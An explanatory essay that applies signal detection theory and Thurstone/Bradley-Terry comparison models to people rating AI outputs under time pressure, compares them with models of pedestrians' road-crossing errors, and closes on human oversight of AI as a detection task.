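# Can signal detection theory predict the errors of people who rate AI outputs under time pressure?

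## How signal detection theory separates a judge's noise from a judge's bias

Signal detection theory is a mathematical model of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence. It treats a judge as someone who gets a noisy impression and answers "yes" when the impression is strong enough. Psychologists first used it on listeners trying to hear faint tones, and later on radiologists, juries and factory inspectors. Raters, who score, compare or approve the outputs of AI systems, do a similar job. They look over a text or a program, often in a hurry, and decide whether something is wrong with it. If the theory holds for raters, a developer could calculate in advance how many more mistakes a shorter time limit would cause. Those mistakes matter because developers train AI systems on the ratings.

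Raters usually have one of two tasks. In a comparison, they see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In an approval, they see one answer and accept or reject it, often with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons of answers to train a language model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Next, they collect comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer and gives higher scores to the kind that raters chose. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Lambert points out that raters only have to prefer the chosen answer to the one beside it, so it may be incorrect.

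The human judgments used to train AI systems can be very quick. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of these comparisons was enough to train a system on most of the tasks.

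### Evidence and a cut-off

When a rater decides whether to approve an answer, the signal to detect is a flaw. Reading the answer gives the rater some evidence that it is flawed, but that evidence is noisy. A sound answer can look suspicious, a flawed one can look fine, and the same rater can get a different impression of the same answer on another day. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces this idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that a sensation is a kind of measurement with random error. Someone who lifts an 18-gram weight and a 20-gram weight will sometimes report that the lighter one is heavier, because on that occasion it did feel heavier.

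The simplest version of the theory assumes that the noise is normally distributed. The evidence from sound outputs then follows a bell curve, and the evidence from flawed outputs follows a second bell curve of the same width, centred on a higher value. The two curves overlap, so some sound outputs produce more evidence of a flaw than some flawed ones do. The rater therefore needs a cut-off, called the criterion, and flags every output whose evidence exceeds it. Flagging a flawed output is a hit, and approving it is a miss. Flagging a sound output is a false alarm, and approving it is a correct rejection. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are enough to describe all four outcomes, because the miss rate is one minus the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate.

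Now measure evidence in standard deviations of the noise, and put the average sound output at 0 and the average flawed output at d′ (read "d-prime"). This distance is the rater's sensitivity. If the criterion sits at k, then

hit rate = Φ(d′ − k)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−k)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. The function z runs the other way, from a share to a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Applying z to the two lines gives d′ − k and −k. Subtracting one from the other removes k:

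d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The criterion is easiest to read as a distance from the neutral point halfway between the bell curves, at d′/2. That distance, k − d′/2, works out as

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

When c is zero, the rater misses flawed outputs exactly as often as they flag sound ones. A positive c is a strict criterion: the rater wants a lot of evidence before flagging anything, and so approves more of everything, good and bad. A negative c is a lenient one. (The words describe the demand for evidence. A rater with a strict criterion is an easy marker.)

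Ordinary accuracy scores mix a judge's noise with the judge's bias. Wixted imagines two people in a memory test, where the signal is a face they have seen before. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones, which makes 84% of their answers correct. The second recognises 98% but wrongly accepts 50%, which makes 74% correct. Yet d′ is 2.0 for both of them. The second person scores lower only because they say "yes" more readily, with a c of −1.

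The distinction has had practical uses. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes quality-control inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change of criterion, and the remedies for that would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity. Differences in criterion also partly explained why radiologists read the same X-ray differently. Radiologists then learned to check all the images with a lenient criterion first and re-examine the positive ones with a strict one. Two raters who reject very different numbers of AI outputs may likewise detect flaws equally well, in which case teaching them more about flaws would not address the difference.

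A rater's hit and false-alarm rates change with the criterion even when d′ stays fixed. At d′ = 1.5, a neutral criterion gives 77% hits and 23% false alarms. A criterion half a standard deviation stricter lowers these rates to 60% and 11%, and one half a standard deviation more lenient than neutral raises them to 89% and 40%. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion gives a bowed line called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A more sensitive rater has a higher curve, while a rater who only becomes more cautious moves along the same curve. The area under the curve ranges from 0.5, for someone who cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones, to 1, for someone who always can. At d′ = 1.5, it is 0.86.

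Stanislaw and Todorov regard the assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide as particularly suspect. Researchers can't test it with one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, but they can with graded answers, because each step on the scale acts as a separate criterion and adds a point to the ROC curve. Flaws in AI outputs range from glaring to nearly invisible, so the curve for flawed outputs is probably wider. If so, a d′ calculated from a single pair of rates will appear to change when only the criterion has moved.

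### What extra time buys

So far the rater has had one impression of each output. Suppose instead that they take n separate looks and average what they get. Each look yields evidence with a mean of 0 for a sound output or m for a flawed one, and a standard deviation of s, so that d′ for a single look is m/s. Averaging leaves the means where they were. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of n looks has a variance of ns². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves s²/n, or a standard deviation of s/√n. Hence

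d′ after n looks = m ÷ (s/√n) = √n × d′ after one look

If the looks come at a steady rate, n is proportional to viewing time, and d′ grows with the square root of time. A rater with a d′ of 1.5 who loses half the time drops to 1.5/√2, or 1.06. With a neutral criterion the whole range looks like this:

| Viewing time | d′ | Hits | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One quarter | 0.75 | 65% | 35% |
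| One half | 1.06 | 70% | 30% |
| Full | 1.50 | 77% | 23% |
| Double | 2.12 | 86% | 14% |
| Four times | 3.00 | 93% | 7% |

Hurrying can look worthwhile because the first half of the time raises the hit rate from 50%, which is chance, to 70%, while the second half adds only seven percentage points.

The table assumes a neutral criterion throughout, but a hurried rater could shift the criterion and still fit the square-root rule. At half the time, 51% hits with 15% false alarms would fit the rule as well as 70% with 30%, and so would 85% with 49%. Matching the old performance of 77% with 23% in half the time would not fit. The rule applies when someone else has fixed the rater's time. For a rater who chooses when to stop, the usual tool is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence adds up until it reaches one of two boundaries.

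In 1967 Swets and Birdsall, in *Deferred decision in human signal detection*, tested the square-root rule on six high-school students. On each trial the students heard six short intervals of noise, and either all of them contained a faint tone or none did. The experimenters multiplied each student's d′ after the first interval by √6 and compared the product with the d′ after the sixth. Three of the students had learned to answer on a four-point scale. Their average d′ rose from 1.07 to 2.92, compared with a predicted 2.62. The other three had learned to answer only yes or no, and their average rose from 1.19 to 2.34, well short of the predicted 2.91. The growth exponents fitted to these averages were about 0.5 for the first group and 0.4 for the second.

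Swets and Birdsall suspected that students with yes-or-no training were making a yes-or-no decision about each piece of evidence and then adding up the decisions, which ignores how strong each piece was. Each group had only three people, but a repeat of the experiment found the same difference. The ratings also confirmed the worry about equal widths, since the evidence in that group varied more when a tone was present than when it was absent.

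The derivation assumes that errors are independent from one look to the next, and this assumption is the one most likely to fail. *Signal Detection by Human Observers*, by Swets, Shipley and colleagues at MIT, varied whether the noise was independent across listening intervals. When each interval had fresh background noise, detectability grew as the square root of the number of intervals. They then replayed identical noise in each interval of a trial, so that listening again could average out only the listener's internal noise. From the result, they estimated that internal and external noise were about equal.

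If a share ρ of the noise variance repeats exactly from look to look, the average of n looks has a variance of s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], and d′ can never rise above 1/√ρ times its first value. When ρ is one half, that ceiling is 1.41 times the first value, and six looks multiply d′ by 1.31, instead of the 2.45 expected if the noise were independent on each look. A rater who rereads a misleading paragraph may be much like a listener who hears the same noise replayed, since the paragraph is just as misleading the second time. More time does not average out systematic errors, which go in the same direction each time.

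The rate at which d′ grows with repeated looks depends on the material, even for simple pictures. Hussain and Bennett (2026), in *Signal detection under multiple observations*, gave people four looks per trial at either striped gratings or noise textures. When the stimulus was the same on every trial, d′ grew with the square root of the number of looks for gratings but fell short of that for textures. When the stimulus changed between trials but stayed the same within each one, d′ for gratings rose faster than the square root from the first look to the second, presumably because people also learned from the first look what to look for. An exponent of one half is therefore a reasonable starting guess, but someone has to check it on the material in question.

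### Choosing between two answers

Comparison has a theory of its own, and it is older. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered how people rank things like handwriting specimens and children's drawings, whose quality no instrument can measure. Each specimen produces an impression of quality that fluctuates from one occasion to the next around a typical value, S. The judge picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. If the two impressions have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of r, the chance that the first specimen wins is

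P(1 beats 2) = Φ[(S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)]

The correlation, r, covers influences like a generous mood, which raises a judge's opinion of both specimens at once. A positive r makes the denominator smaller, so such a mood largely cancels out. In Thurstone's simplest case, r is zero and both standard deviations are 1, so the chance becomes Φ[(S₁ − S₂)/√2].

When a rater compares two answers, the bell-curve noise is the same but there is no criterion. If one answer is flawed and the other is sound, the gap between them is d′, and the rater picks the sound one with probability Φ(d′/√2). Stanislaw and Todorov show that this probability equals the area under the ROC curve, which links results from comparisons to results from single approvals. At d′ = 1.5 it is 86% if each answer gets as much time as a single approval would. If the rater splits that time between the two answers, it falls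 to 77%, exactly the accuracy of a single approval with a neutral criterion. On this model, comparison removes the criterion but doesn't improve accuracy per second. Bias can still enter if the rater favours one position, such as the left.

Calculating a hit rate in signal detection theory requires knowing which outputs are flawed, whereas Thurstone's law requires only the raters' choices. Thurstone wrote in a companion article, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, that the proportions used in the law are "merely proportions of similar judgments" and that there is no objective standard by which any of them is correct. The law can therefore scale opinions as easily as weights. But if every rater overlooks the same flaw, the flawed answer gets a high value of S and nothing in the data looks odd. Thurstone saw a related problem, as he thought it safe to pool many judges' impressions into one bell curve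 unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices" about parts of the specimen.

RLHF mostly uses a close relative of this law, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets the two side by side. Thurstone's noise is Gaussian, and Bradley and Terry's is logistic, which gives a simpler formula:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

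Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. With a suitable change of scale, the two formulas never differ by more than about one percentage point, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry version the canonical way to build a reward model. The developer adjusts the model's scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the probabilities.

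Under the formula, a preference of 86% corresponds to a score gap of 1.78, and a preference of 77% to a gap of 1.23. Halving the raters' time therefore shrinks the gap that the reward model learns by almost a third. If the raters' errors are pure noise, the better answer still scores higher, given enough comparisons. But a systematic error can put the worse answer first, and collecting more comparisons then only makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

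Christiano and colleagues had to amend the formula, under which errors fall to zero when one clip is far better than the other. People keep making some errors however large the difference is, so the amended model assumes a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so the predicted probability of preferring either clip cannot exceed 95%. These random errors are also noise, but the square-root rule does not cover them.

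### Describing errors and predicting them

A model can fit every recorded error and still fail to predict the next batch. Because d′ and c are two parameters calculated from only two numbers, one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, they fit any pair of rates perfectly unless a rate is exactly 0 or 1. That fit is therefore no evidence that raters work the way the theory describes.

With larger data sets, a model can fail to fit. An ROC curve with five points may not have the shape the model predicts. Ten answers make 45 possible pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model has to fit them all with only nine independent score differences. Even then, a good fit only shows that the model describes the judgments it was fitted to.

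Predicting errors means estimating the parameters in one condition and using them to calculate the errors in another before observing them. Swets and Birdsall did this when they multiplied the first d′ by √6. The Bradley-Terry model also allows such predictions. If raters prefer answer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they should prefer A to C 84% of the time, even if they have never seen that pair. The calculation can be wrong because it assumes that preferences are transitive and depend only on differences in score, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that both assumptions fail in practice. RLHF must still rely on such predictions, since most of the answers the reward model scores have never been seen by a rater.

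To test the theory fairly on raters under time pressure, experimenters would first give them outputs whose flaws the experimenters already know, under one time limit, and estimate the raters' sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). From these estimates, they would predict the hit and false-alarm rates for a different time limit, another kind of output, or outputs from a model that has since trained on the same raters' approval. Only then would they collect the new judgments. The theory passes if the predicted rates are close to the observed ones, and closer than a forecast that error rates will stay the same. It has to predict c as well as d′, because d′ alone determines the ROC curve but not where on it the raters will fall. The experimenters also have to commit to both values beforehand, because a d′ that they re-estimate after every change of conditions will always fit.

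## How noisy vision explains pedestrians' misjudgments of approaching vehicles

Crossing a road is also a yes-or-no decision that people make quickly from noisy evidence. Its dangers are easier to measure than the flaws in an AI output, because an experimenter can set a car's speed and distance exactly and so knows which crossings are safe. Researchers have used this control to build models of pedestrians' errors that include much more than a noisy impression and a cut-off.

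A pedestrian's margin of safety depends mainly on time to arrival, the seconds left before the vehicle reaches the crossing line. At a steady speed, this is the distance divided by the speed. A car 32 metres away at 25 km/h and a car 64 metres away at 50 km/h both arrive in 4.6 seconds, but people step out more often in front of the faster car.

According to *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions* (2019), Moore showed in 1953 that speed and distance both influence when people cross, and Cohen and colleagues began to study time to arrival two years later. Many experiments have since found that pedestrians prefer to cross in front of faster cars. This preference is unsafe because a car at twice the speed hits with four times the energy. The error is systematic because people tend to make it in the same direction.

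### Distance and looming

Pedestrians may misjudge approaching vehicles because they pay too much attention to distance. When two cars will arrive at the same moment, the faster one is further away and so looks safer. Petzoldt (2014), in *On the relationship between pedestrian gap acceptance and time to arrival estimates*, connected the gaps people chose with their estimates of when a car would arrive. Speed distorted the estimates, which could explain its similar effect on the choices, so pedestrians may be choosing sensibly based on wrong estimates.

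Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Unsafe Pedestrian Road Crossing Behaviours Using a Psychophysics-based Gap Acceptance Model*, proposed that pedestrians respond to looming, the growth of a vehicle's image as it approaches. They measured looming as the rate at which the visual angle between the two sides of the car increases:

rate of growth = wv / (Z² + w²/4)

Here w is the car's width, v its speed and Z its distance. Beyond a few metres the w²/4 hardly matters. If the car is T seconds away, then Z = vT, and the rate is roughly w/(vT²). Doubling the speed while keeping the arrival time the same therefore halves the rate. For a car 1.95 metres wide and 4.6 seconds away, the image grows by 0.77 degrees per second at 25 km/h but only 0.38 at 50 km/h. A pedestrian who goes by looming will feel less threatened by the faster car. (At equal distances it is the other way round,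 and the faster car looms more.)

Tian, Markkula and colleagues later extended this model to streams of traffic, in *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic*. The chance of crossing is a logistic function of looming, similar in form to the Bradley-Terry formula for comparing answers. They added two rules. Pedestrians are reluctant to cross in front of a car that looms at least as much as one they have already let pass, and they tend to wait if the next gap looks better than the current one. These rules made the model fit significantly better, so a pedestrian's cut-off seems to depend partly on the other cars in view and those that have already passed.

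In both explanations, the preference for faster cars is a flaw that comes from using a cue that is usually helpful but misleading here. Neither addresses what a pedestrian with imperfect eyesight should do instead.

### A simulated pedestrian with imperfect sight

Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) address this question in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*. Bounded optimality means doing as well as possible given the limits of one's perception and thought. They specified what a pedestrian can see and wants, then had a computer search for the behaviour that works best under those conditions. If the best behaviour includes a preference for crossing in front of faster cars, the preference alone doesn't show that people reason badly.

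The simulated pedestrian judges distance from how far below the horizon the car appears. For someone whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground, a car 32 metres away is 2.9 degrees below the horizon, and a car 64 metres away is 1.4 degrees below it. Every tenth of a second the pedestrian gets a new reading of this angle, with a random error whose standard deviation, σᵥ, is the same at all distances. The same angular error means a much larger error in metres when the car is far away. Wang and colleagues calculate its standard deviation as

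σₓ = |d₁| × (1 − h / [d × tan(arctan(h/d) + σᵥ)])

where h is the eye height, d is the distance from the pedestrian to the car, and d₁ is the car's distance along the road from the crossing point. When σᵥ is small compared with the angle itself, this is close to d²σᵥ/h, so doubling the distance makes the error four times as large.

The pedestrian then combines the readings into a belief about where the car is and how fast it is moving. The model does this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. The filter predicts the car's next position from its current estimate, then averages the prediction with the new reading, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Suppose the prediction is 30 metres with a standard deviation of 10, and the reading is 40 metres with a standard deviation of 20. The reading has four times the variance, so it gets a fifth of the weight,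 and the new estimate is 32 metres with a standard deviation of about 9. The filter outputs this uncertainty along with the position, so the simulated pedestrian also has an estimate of its own likely error.

The simulated pedestrian earns 20 points for crossing safely, loses 20 for a collision, and loses a small amount for each moment of waiting. Some versions of the model also subtract a penalty for crossing in front of a looming car, equal to a weight, c, divided by the car's time to arrival. Wang and colleagues call this penalty looming aversion. It represents the discomfort people feel when something rushes towards them, whether or not it will hit them.

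Finally, the simulated pedestrian learns by reinforcement learning, without any data from people. It tries actions and repeats the ones that earn more reward. Every tenth of a second, it chooses to go or wait. Its rewards had stopped improving after 25,000 simulated crossings, or 45,000 for the most complicated version. In some of these crossings, a car was only one second away, because otherwise the simulated pedestrian could have learned to go immediately every time.

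### Twenty people and four models

The human data came from a virtual-reality experiment that Giles and colleagues published in 2019. Twenty people, average age 28, stood at a virtual zebra crossing on a road 5.85 metres wide. When they turned their heads to the right, a car appeared 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9 seconds away, travelling at 25 or 50 km/h. They pressed a button when they felt safe to cross, and the headset then moved them across the virtual road at walking pace. Each person saw six cars that kept their speed and eight that braked to a stop, which gave 280 trials across the group.

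As expected, people accepted longer gaps more often. They also accepted more gaps in front of the faster car at 4.6 and 6.9 seconds, but the evidence for this was weak. The p-values were 0.06 and 0.08, which means that if speed made no difference, chance would still produce a difference at least this large in 6% or 8% of such experiments, above the usual cut-off of 5%. Each person saw each situation only once, so each comparison was between two sets of 20 decisions. The evidence from when people pressed the button was clearer, with a significant effect of speed at 4.6 seconds. Other experiments have established the effect independently, but data from these 20 people are a weak test of any model's account of its size.

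Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the simulated pedestrian. Depending on the version, they adjusted the amount of visual noise, the weight on looming, or both for each participant to fit that person's button presses.

| Version | Fitted numbers | AIC | Mean deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect sight, no looming aversion | 0 | 2578 | 2.90 s |
| Looming aversion only | 20 | 1227 | 0.94 s |
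| Visual noise only | 20 | 1215 | 1.30 s |
| Visual noise and looming aversion | 40 | 1146 | 0.34 s |

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) measures how badly a model fits the data and adds a penalty for each fitted parameter, so a lower AIC is better. The mean deviation is the average difference between predicted and observed crossing times.

With perfect sight and no looming aversion, the simulated pedestrian crossed immediately when the car was 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9 seconds away and waited only when it was one second away. This is the ideal policy, but people behaved very differently. Adding noise alone produced a preference for faster cars at 4.6 seconds. It also gave a slightly better AIC than looming aversion alone, but its crossing times were less accurate. Only the version with both came within about a third of a second of people's crossing times, so visual noise explains just part of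 the behaviour.

The combined version also reproduced what people did when the car braked. People crossed sooner in front of initially slower cars when the braking car started 2.3 seconds away, but in front of initially faster ones when it started 6.9 seconds away. They also crossed sooner when the car stopped eight metres short of them rather than four. According to Wang and colleagues, no earlier model had captured all of these patterns together with the effects of arrival time and speed on gap acceptance.

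The comparison was less fair to looming than it appears. Wang and colleagues based their penalty on the inverse of the time to arrival, which is the same for a slow car and a fast car that will arrive together. A version with only that penalty could not make the simulated pedestrian more willing to cross in front of the faster car, and its results for the two speeds were identical. The measure used by Tian and colleagues is half as large for a car that arrives at the same time but travels twice as fast, so a penalty based on it would make the pedestrian more willing to cross in front of the faster car even with perfect sight. The table therefore doesn't show that noise explains the speed effect better than looming does.

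It is also unclear whether the model needs separate parameters for each person. When Wang and colleagues used one level of noise and one looming weight for everyone instead of individual values, the AIC improved from 1146 to 1098, and the mean deviation rose only from 0.34 to 0.36 seconds. *Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported the opposite result, with individual noise levels improving the AIC from 113 to 57. That version included visual noise as the only limit and used the 120 trials with cars at constant speed. Some of the apparent differences in eyesight may have been differences in something the earlier model left out.

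All of these figures measure fit rather than prediction, because Wang and colleagues chose the parameters and scored the models on the same trials. The speed effect is closer to being a prediction. The 2023 model was trained without human data and had no rule about speed, and its preference for faster cars surprised the people who built it. However, the preference did not appear at quite the right gap lengths. The model favoured faster cars at gaps of 2.3 seconds, when people almost never crossed, and showed no preference at 6.9 seconds, because it accepted every gap of that length.

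### How noise can turn into bias

In the simplest signal detection model, noise makes judgments vary but doesn't bias them in any particular direction. Wang and colleagues' main claim is that noise can also bias judgments consistently, because someone who knows their evidence is poor will act differently from someone who knows it is good.

Under their reward scheme, if p is the chance of a collision, crossing now is worth 20(1 − p) − 20p, or 20 − 40p points. Waiting for the car to pass is safe and the explicit penalty for it is tiny, but the learning algorithm also discounts rewards by 1% for every tenth of a second of delay, so 20 points after a five-second wait are worth about 12 now. Ignoring looming, the best policy is then to cross whenever 20 − 40p is more than 12, which means whenever the chance of a collision is below about 20%.

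Suppose two cars both seem to be 4.6 seconds away, and a pedestrian needs three seconds to get clear. If the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of one second for the first car and two seconds for the second, the chance that the car will arrive too soon is 5% for the first and 21% for the second. The pedestrian should cross in front of the first car and wait for the second, even though the best estimate of arrival time is the same for both. An onlooker who timed the two gaps would find them equal and might well call the pedestrian's different choices a bias.

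Asking a hundred such pedestrians to vote wouldn't help, because most of them would make the same choice for the same reason. If they pooled their estimates before deciding, and their errors were independent, the average would be ten times more precise than a single estimate, and it would be clear that both cars were safe. Counting votes can't achieve this because a yes or no leaves out how uncertain each person was.

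Noise can also distort the estimates themselves. Someone who sees speed poorly can estimate it better by relying partly on typical speeds, but this makes fast cars seem slower than they are and slow cars seem faster. Suppose a pedestrian sees distance perfectly but places each car's speed halfway between its true value and the average of the experiment's two speeds. When both cars are 4.6 seconds away, the fast one will seem 5.2 seconds away and the slow one 3.7. This would fit Petzoldt's finding that speed distorts people's estimates of arrival. The filter in the 2025 model can't produce this error at the start, because its initial probability distribution for the car's speed is centred on the true value, which a real pedestrian doesn't know.

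### Where the explanation runs into trouble

Noise can explain why people prefer faster cars only if a slow car's arrival is harder to judge than that of a fast car with the same time to arrival. Wang and colleagues found this in their simulation, where the filter's first estimates of arrival time were more spread out for slower cars. They call this their "best interpretation" of the speed effect but admit that they cannot fully explain it.

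If visual noise were the only source of uncertainty, the model would get the speed effect backwards, because a cautious pedestrian would be warier of the faster car. With σᵥ at 0.1 and 4.6 seconds until arrival, the error in the car's position has a standard deviation of 21 metres for the slow car and 51 metres for the fast one, or 3.1 and 3.7 seconds at their respective speeds. The fast car's error is larger in seconds because the car is further away, and the same is true at the other arrival times.

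The extra spread for slow cars must therefore come from another part of the model, most likely the simulated pedestrian's starting uncertainty, before the first reading. The filter starts with the same uncertainty about every car's speed, equal to the standard deviation of the speeds in the experiment. This is about 3.5 metres per second, which is half the slow car's speed but only a quarter of the fast car's. The filter also starts with the same uncertainty in metres about every car's position, and the slow car takes twice as long as the fast car to cover the same distance. Both assumptions make the slow car's arrival time more uncertain.

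If this is right, the speed effect depends more on an assumption about what the pedestrian initially expects than on the noise at the eye. The assumption could be true of people, but the experiment didn't measure it. Its effect would be easy to test in the simulation by starting the filter with an uncertainty proportional to each car's speed and position. If the preference for faster cars then disappeared, the initial belief would be responsible.

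Wang's doctoral thesis, *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), gives two conflicting explanations of the speed effect. The chapter that reprints the 2025 paper links it to greater uncertainty at lower speeds, while the concluding chapter attributes it to greater uncertainty at higher speeds. The second explanation agrees with the noise formula, but under it a cautious pedestrian would have no reason to prefer the faster car.

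The simulated pedestrian crosses at once when it has perfect sight and no looming aversion. In the combined model, more noise makes it cross slightly earlier on average, so noise doesn't always make it more careful. Wang and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian who sees well can time the crossing to avoid the worst of the looming, while one who sees badly gains little by waiting. Without running the model, a forecaster could not have known whether worse eyesight would lead to earlier or later crossings.

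The size of σᵥ raises a further doubt. The 2025 study tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If these are radians, as the formula implies, the smallest nonzero value is an error of 5.7 degrees. That is about twice the angle the pedestrian is trying to read when the car is 32 metres away, so a single reading would be nearly useless. The simulated pedestrian can still make usable estimates because it gets ten readings a second and the filter treats their errors as independent. If some of the error repeated from one reading to the next, as it did for the listeners who heard the same noise replayed, the filter would underestimate the error in its estimates.

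A policy is optimal only under the rewards chosen for it, and these may not match what pedestrians value. Few pedestrians would knowingly take a one-in-five risk of being hit to save five seconds. The model also assigns the same penalty to a collision at 25 km/h and one at 50. If faster collisions carried a larger penalty, the best policy might have a weaker preference for crossing in front of faster cars, or none. Wang retrained the models with different rewards to check some of these choices. When the reward for crossing was 4 instead of 20, the four versions kept the same ranking. At 100, some of them fitted worse and crossed more aggressively. The ranking is therefore fairly robust, but each version's behaviour still depends on rewards the researchers picked by hand.

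### Models in which evidence builds up

Giles and colleagues, whose 2019 paper supplied the virtual-reality data, modelled the decision as it unfolds, using a drift-diffusion model. In the ordinary version, evidence builds up towards a boundary at a constant average rate. That makes little sense for an approaching car, because what the pedestrian sees changes from moment to moment, so they let the rate vary during the trial.

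In 2021, Pekkanen and colleagues also applied a variable-rate model to crossing. According to Wang and colleagues, it reproduced the effects of arrival time, vehicle speed and stopping distance, but not the tendency to cross sooner in front of a slow car that is yielding. The model was so complicated that Pekkanen and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all participants, and it matched the observed times only to a limited extent. Using a single set is less of a weakness than it sounds, because a single set also gave the best AIC in Wang and colleagues' own study.

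For an accumulation model, the researcher specifies how evidence turns into a decision and fits the boundaries and rates to people's behaviour, whereas for a bounded-optimality model, the researcher specifies the goal and the limits, and the decision rule comes from learning. This makes a bounded-optimality model harder to adjust to fit the data, but also harder to understand. An accumulation model can produce hesitation and variable timing without the assumption that people have found the best policy.

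In 2023, Markkula and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a model of road users that included sensory noise, beliefs that update with new evidence, evidence accumulation and a calculation of each action's future value. The model reproduced several known patterns in how drivers and pedestrians interact. But the researchers also pointed out the limits of building such models by hand, since every new situation needs new mechanisms.

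*Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) extends Wang's earlier model by having the simulated pedestrian choose a walking speed, with a penalty for effort. The model was compared with people who walked across a simulated road between two cars that were three or five seconds apart. A version with both noisy vision and walking effort matched people better than a version with only one of them, and it explained changes in walking speed as a trade-off between saving time and saving effort.

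In the same work, however, the model predicted far too many collisions. Wang reports a collision rate of 0.2% for people in this experiment, 2.7% for the version of the model with both limits, and 4.0% and 4.4% for the versions with one limit. A model can thus get the usual pattern of behaviour right and still predict more than ten times too many of the rare errors that matter most. Wang attributes the difference to simplifications in the model and randomness in the learning, but also accepts that emotions, social conventions and rules of thumb may guide real pedestrians in ways that no calculation of rewards captures.

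### Time, belief and reward

In signal detection theory, the signal at a crossing is a gap too short to use. Stepping out into one is a miss, and waiting when there was time to cross is a false alarm. A pedestrian who is more willing to cross in front of faster cars has a stricter criterion for judging those gaps too short. The textbook theory can describe this with two values of the criterion, c, one for each speed, but it gives no reason in advance why they should differ.

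The crossing models also account for time, because the evidence changes while the pedestrian looks. As the car comes closer, its position gets easier to judge, but the gap is also closing, so a better-informed decision may come too late. The models therefore predict when someone will act as well as what they will choose. This matters most with cars that yield. Pedestrians then cross in two waves, some well before the car has slowed and others once it is clearly stopping, and a model with only one impression and one cut-off cannot produce that pattern.

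The simulated pedestrian also has a belief, made up of an estimate and a measure of how far to trust it, rather than a single number for the strength of the evidence. Both depend on earlier readings and on what the pedestrian expected to see. Two cars can therefore give the same estimate but call for different decisions, because the pedestrian may trust one estimate more than the other.

Reward then determines where the cut-off goes. With textbook signal detection theory, a researcher can already calculate the best fixed cut-off from how common signals are and the penalty for each kind of error. In the crossing models, the cut-off can move from moment to moment as the belief becomes more certain and the penalty for waiting accumulates.

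Together, these additions make d′ and c depend on each other. The earlier table of viewing times kept the criterion neutral while d′ fell, but a judge making the best use of worse evidence will usually move the criterion too, in a direction that depends on which error does more harm. Forecasting both numbers therefore requires knowing what the judge stands to gain and lose. Even for pedestrians, who clearly want to avoid being hit, Wang and colleagues had to set the main rewards by hand and add an aversion to looming before the model's crossing times came close to people's.

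## The case for modelling a rater as a noisy detector of flaws

Several researchers think textbook signal detection theory is already a good way to study people who check the work of AI.

Laws and ethical guidelines often require a person to oversee AI systems in high-risk settings. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that this reduces risk only if the person reliably detects errors, meaning inaccurate or unfair outputs. The paper divides the influences on detection into those that affect sensitivity and those that affect response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence. A loan officer who lets through too many of an AI's bad decisions may not recognise them, or may have doubts but want more proof before objecting. As with the factory inspectors, the two problems need different remedies.

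To apply the theory, researchers must know which outputs are actually flawed, and unfairness has no obvious test. Calling an output unfair may be a hit under one standard of fairness and a false alarm under another, so Langer and colleagues ask researchers to choose a standard first. The same difficulty arises whenever raters of AI answers are judging tone or emphasis. Langer and colleagues' argument is also conceptual. According to *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), psychologists have often speculated about the sensitivity and response bias of people who judge whether discrimination has occurred, but are only now starting to measure them.

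*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds the idea into a wider framework for oversight. It treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to intervene. The cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. In this framework, an overseer may also need to take over when a system fails, and needs the authority and means to act on what they find, because even perfect sensitivity (d′) prevents no harm if they can't stop any outputs. Signal detection theory fits raters better than it fits most overseers, because raters usually only have to press a button to intervene.

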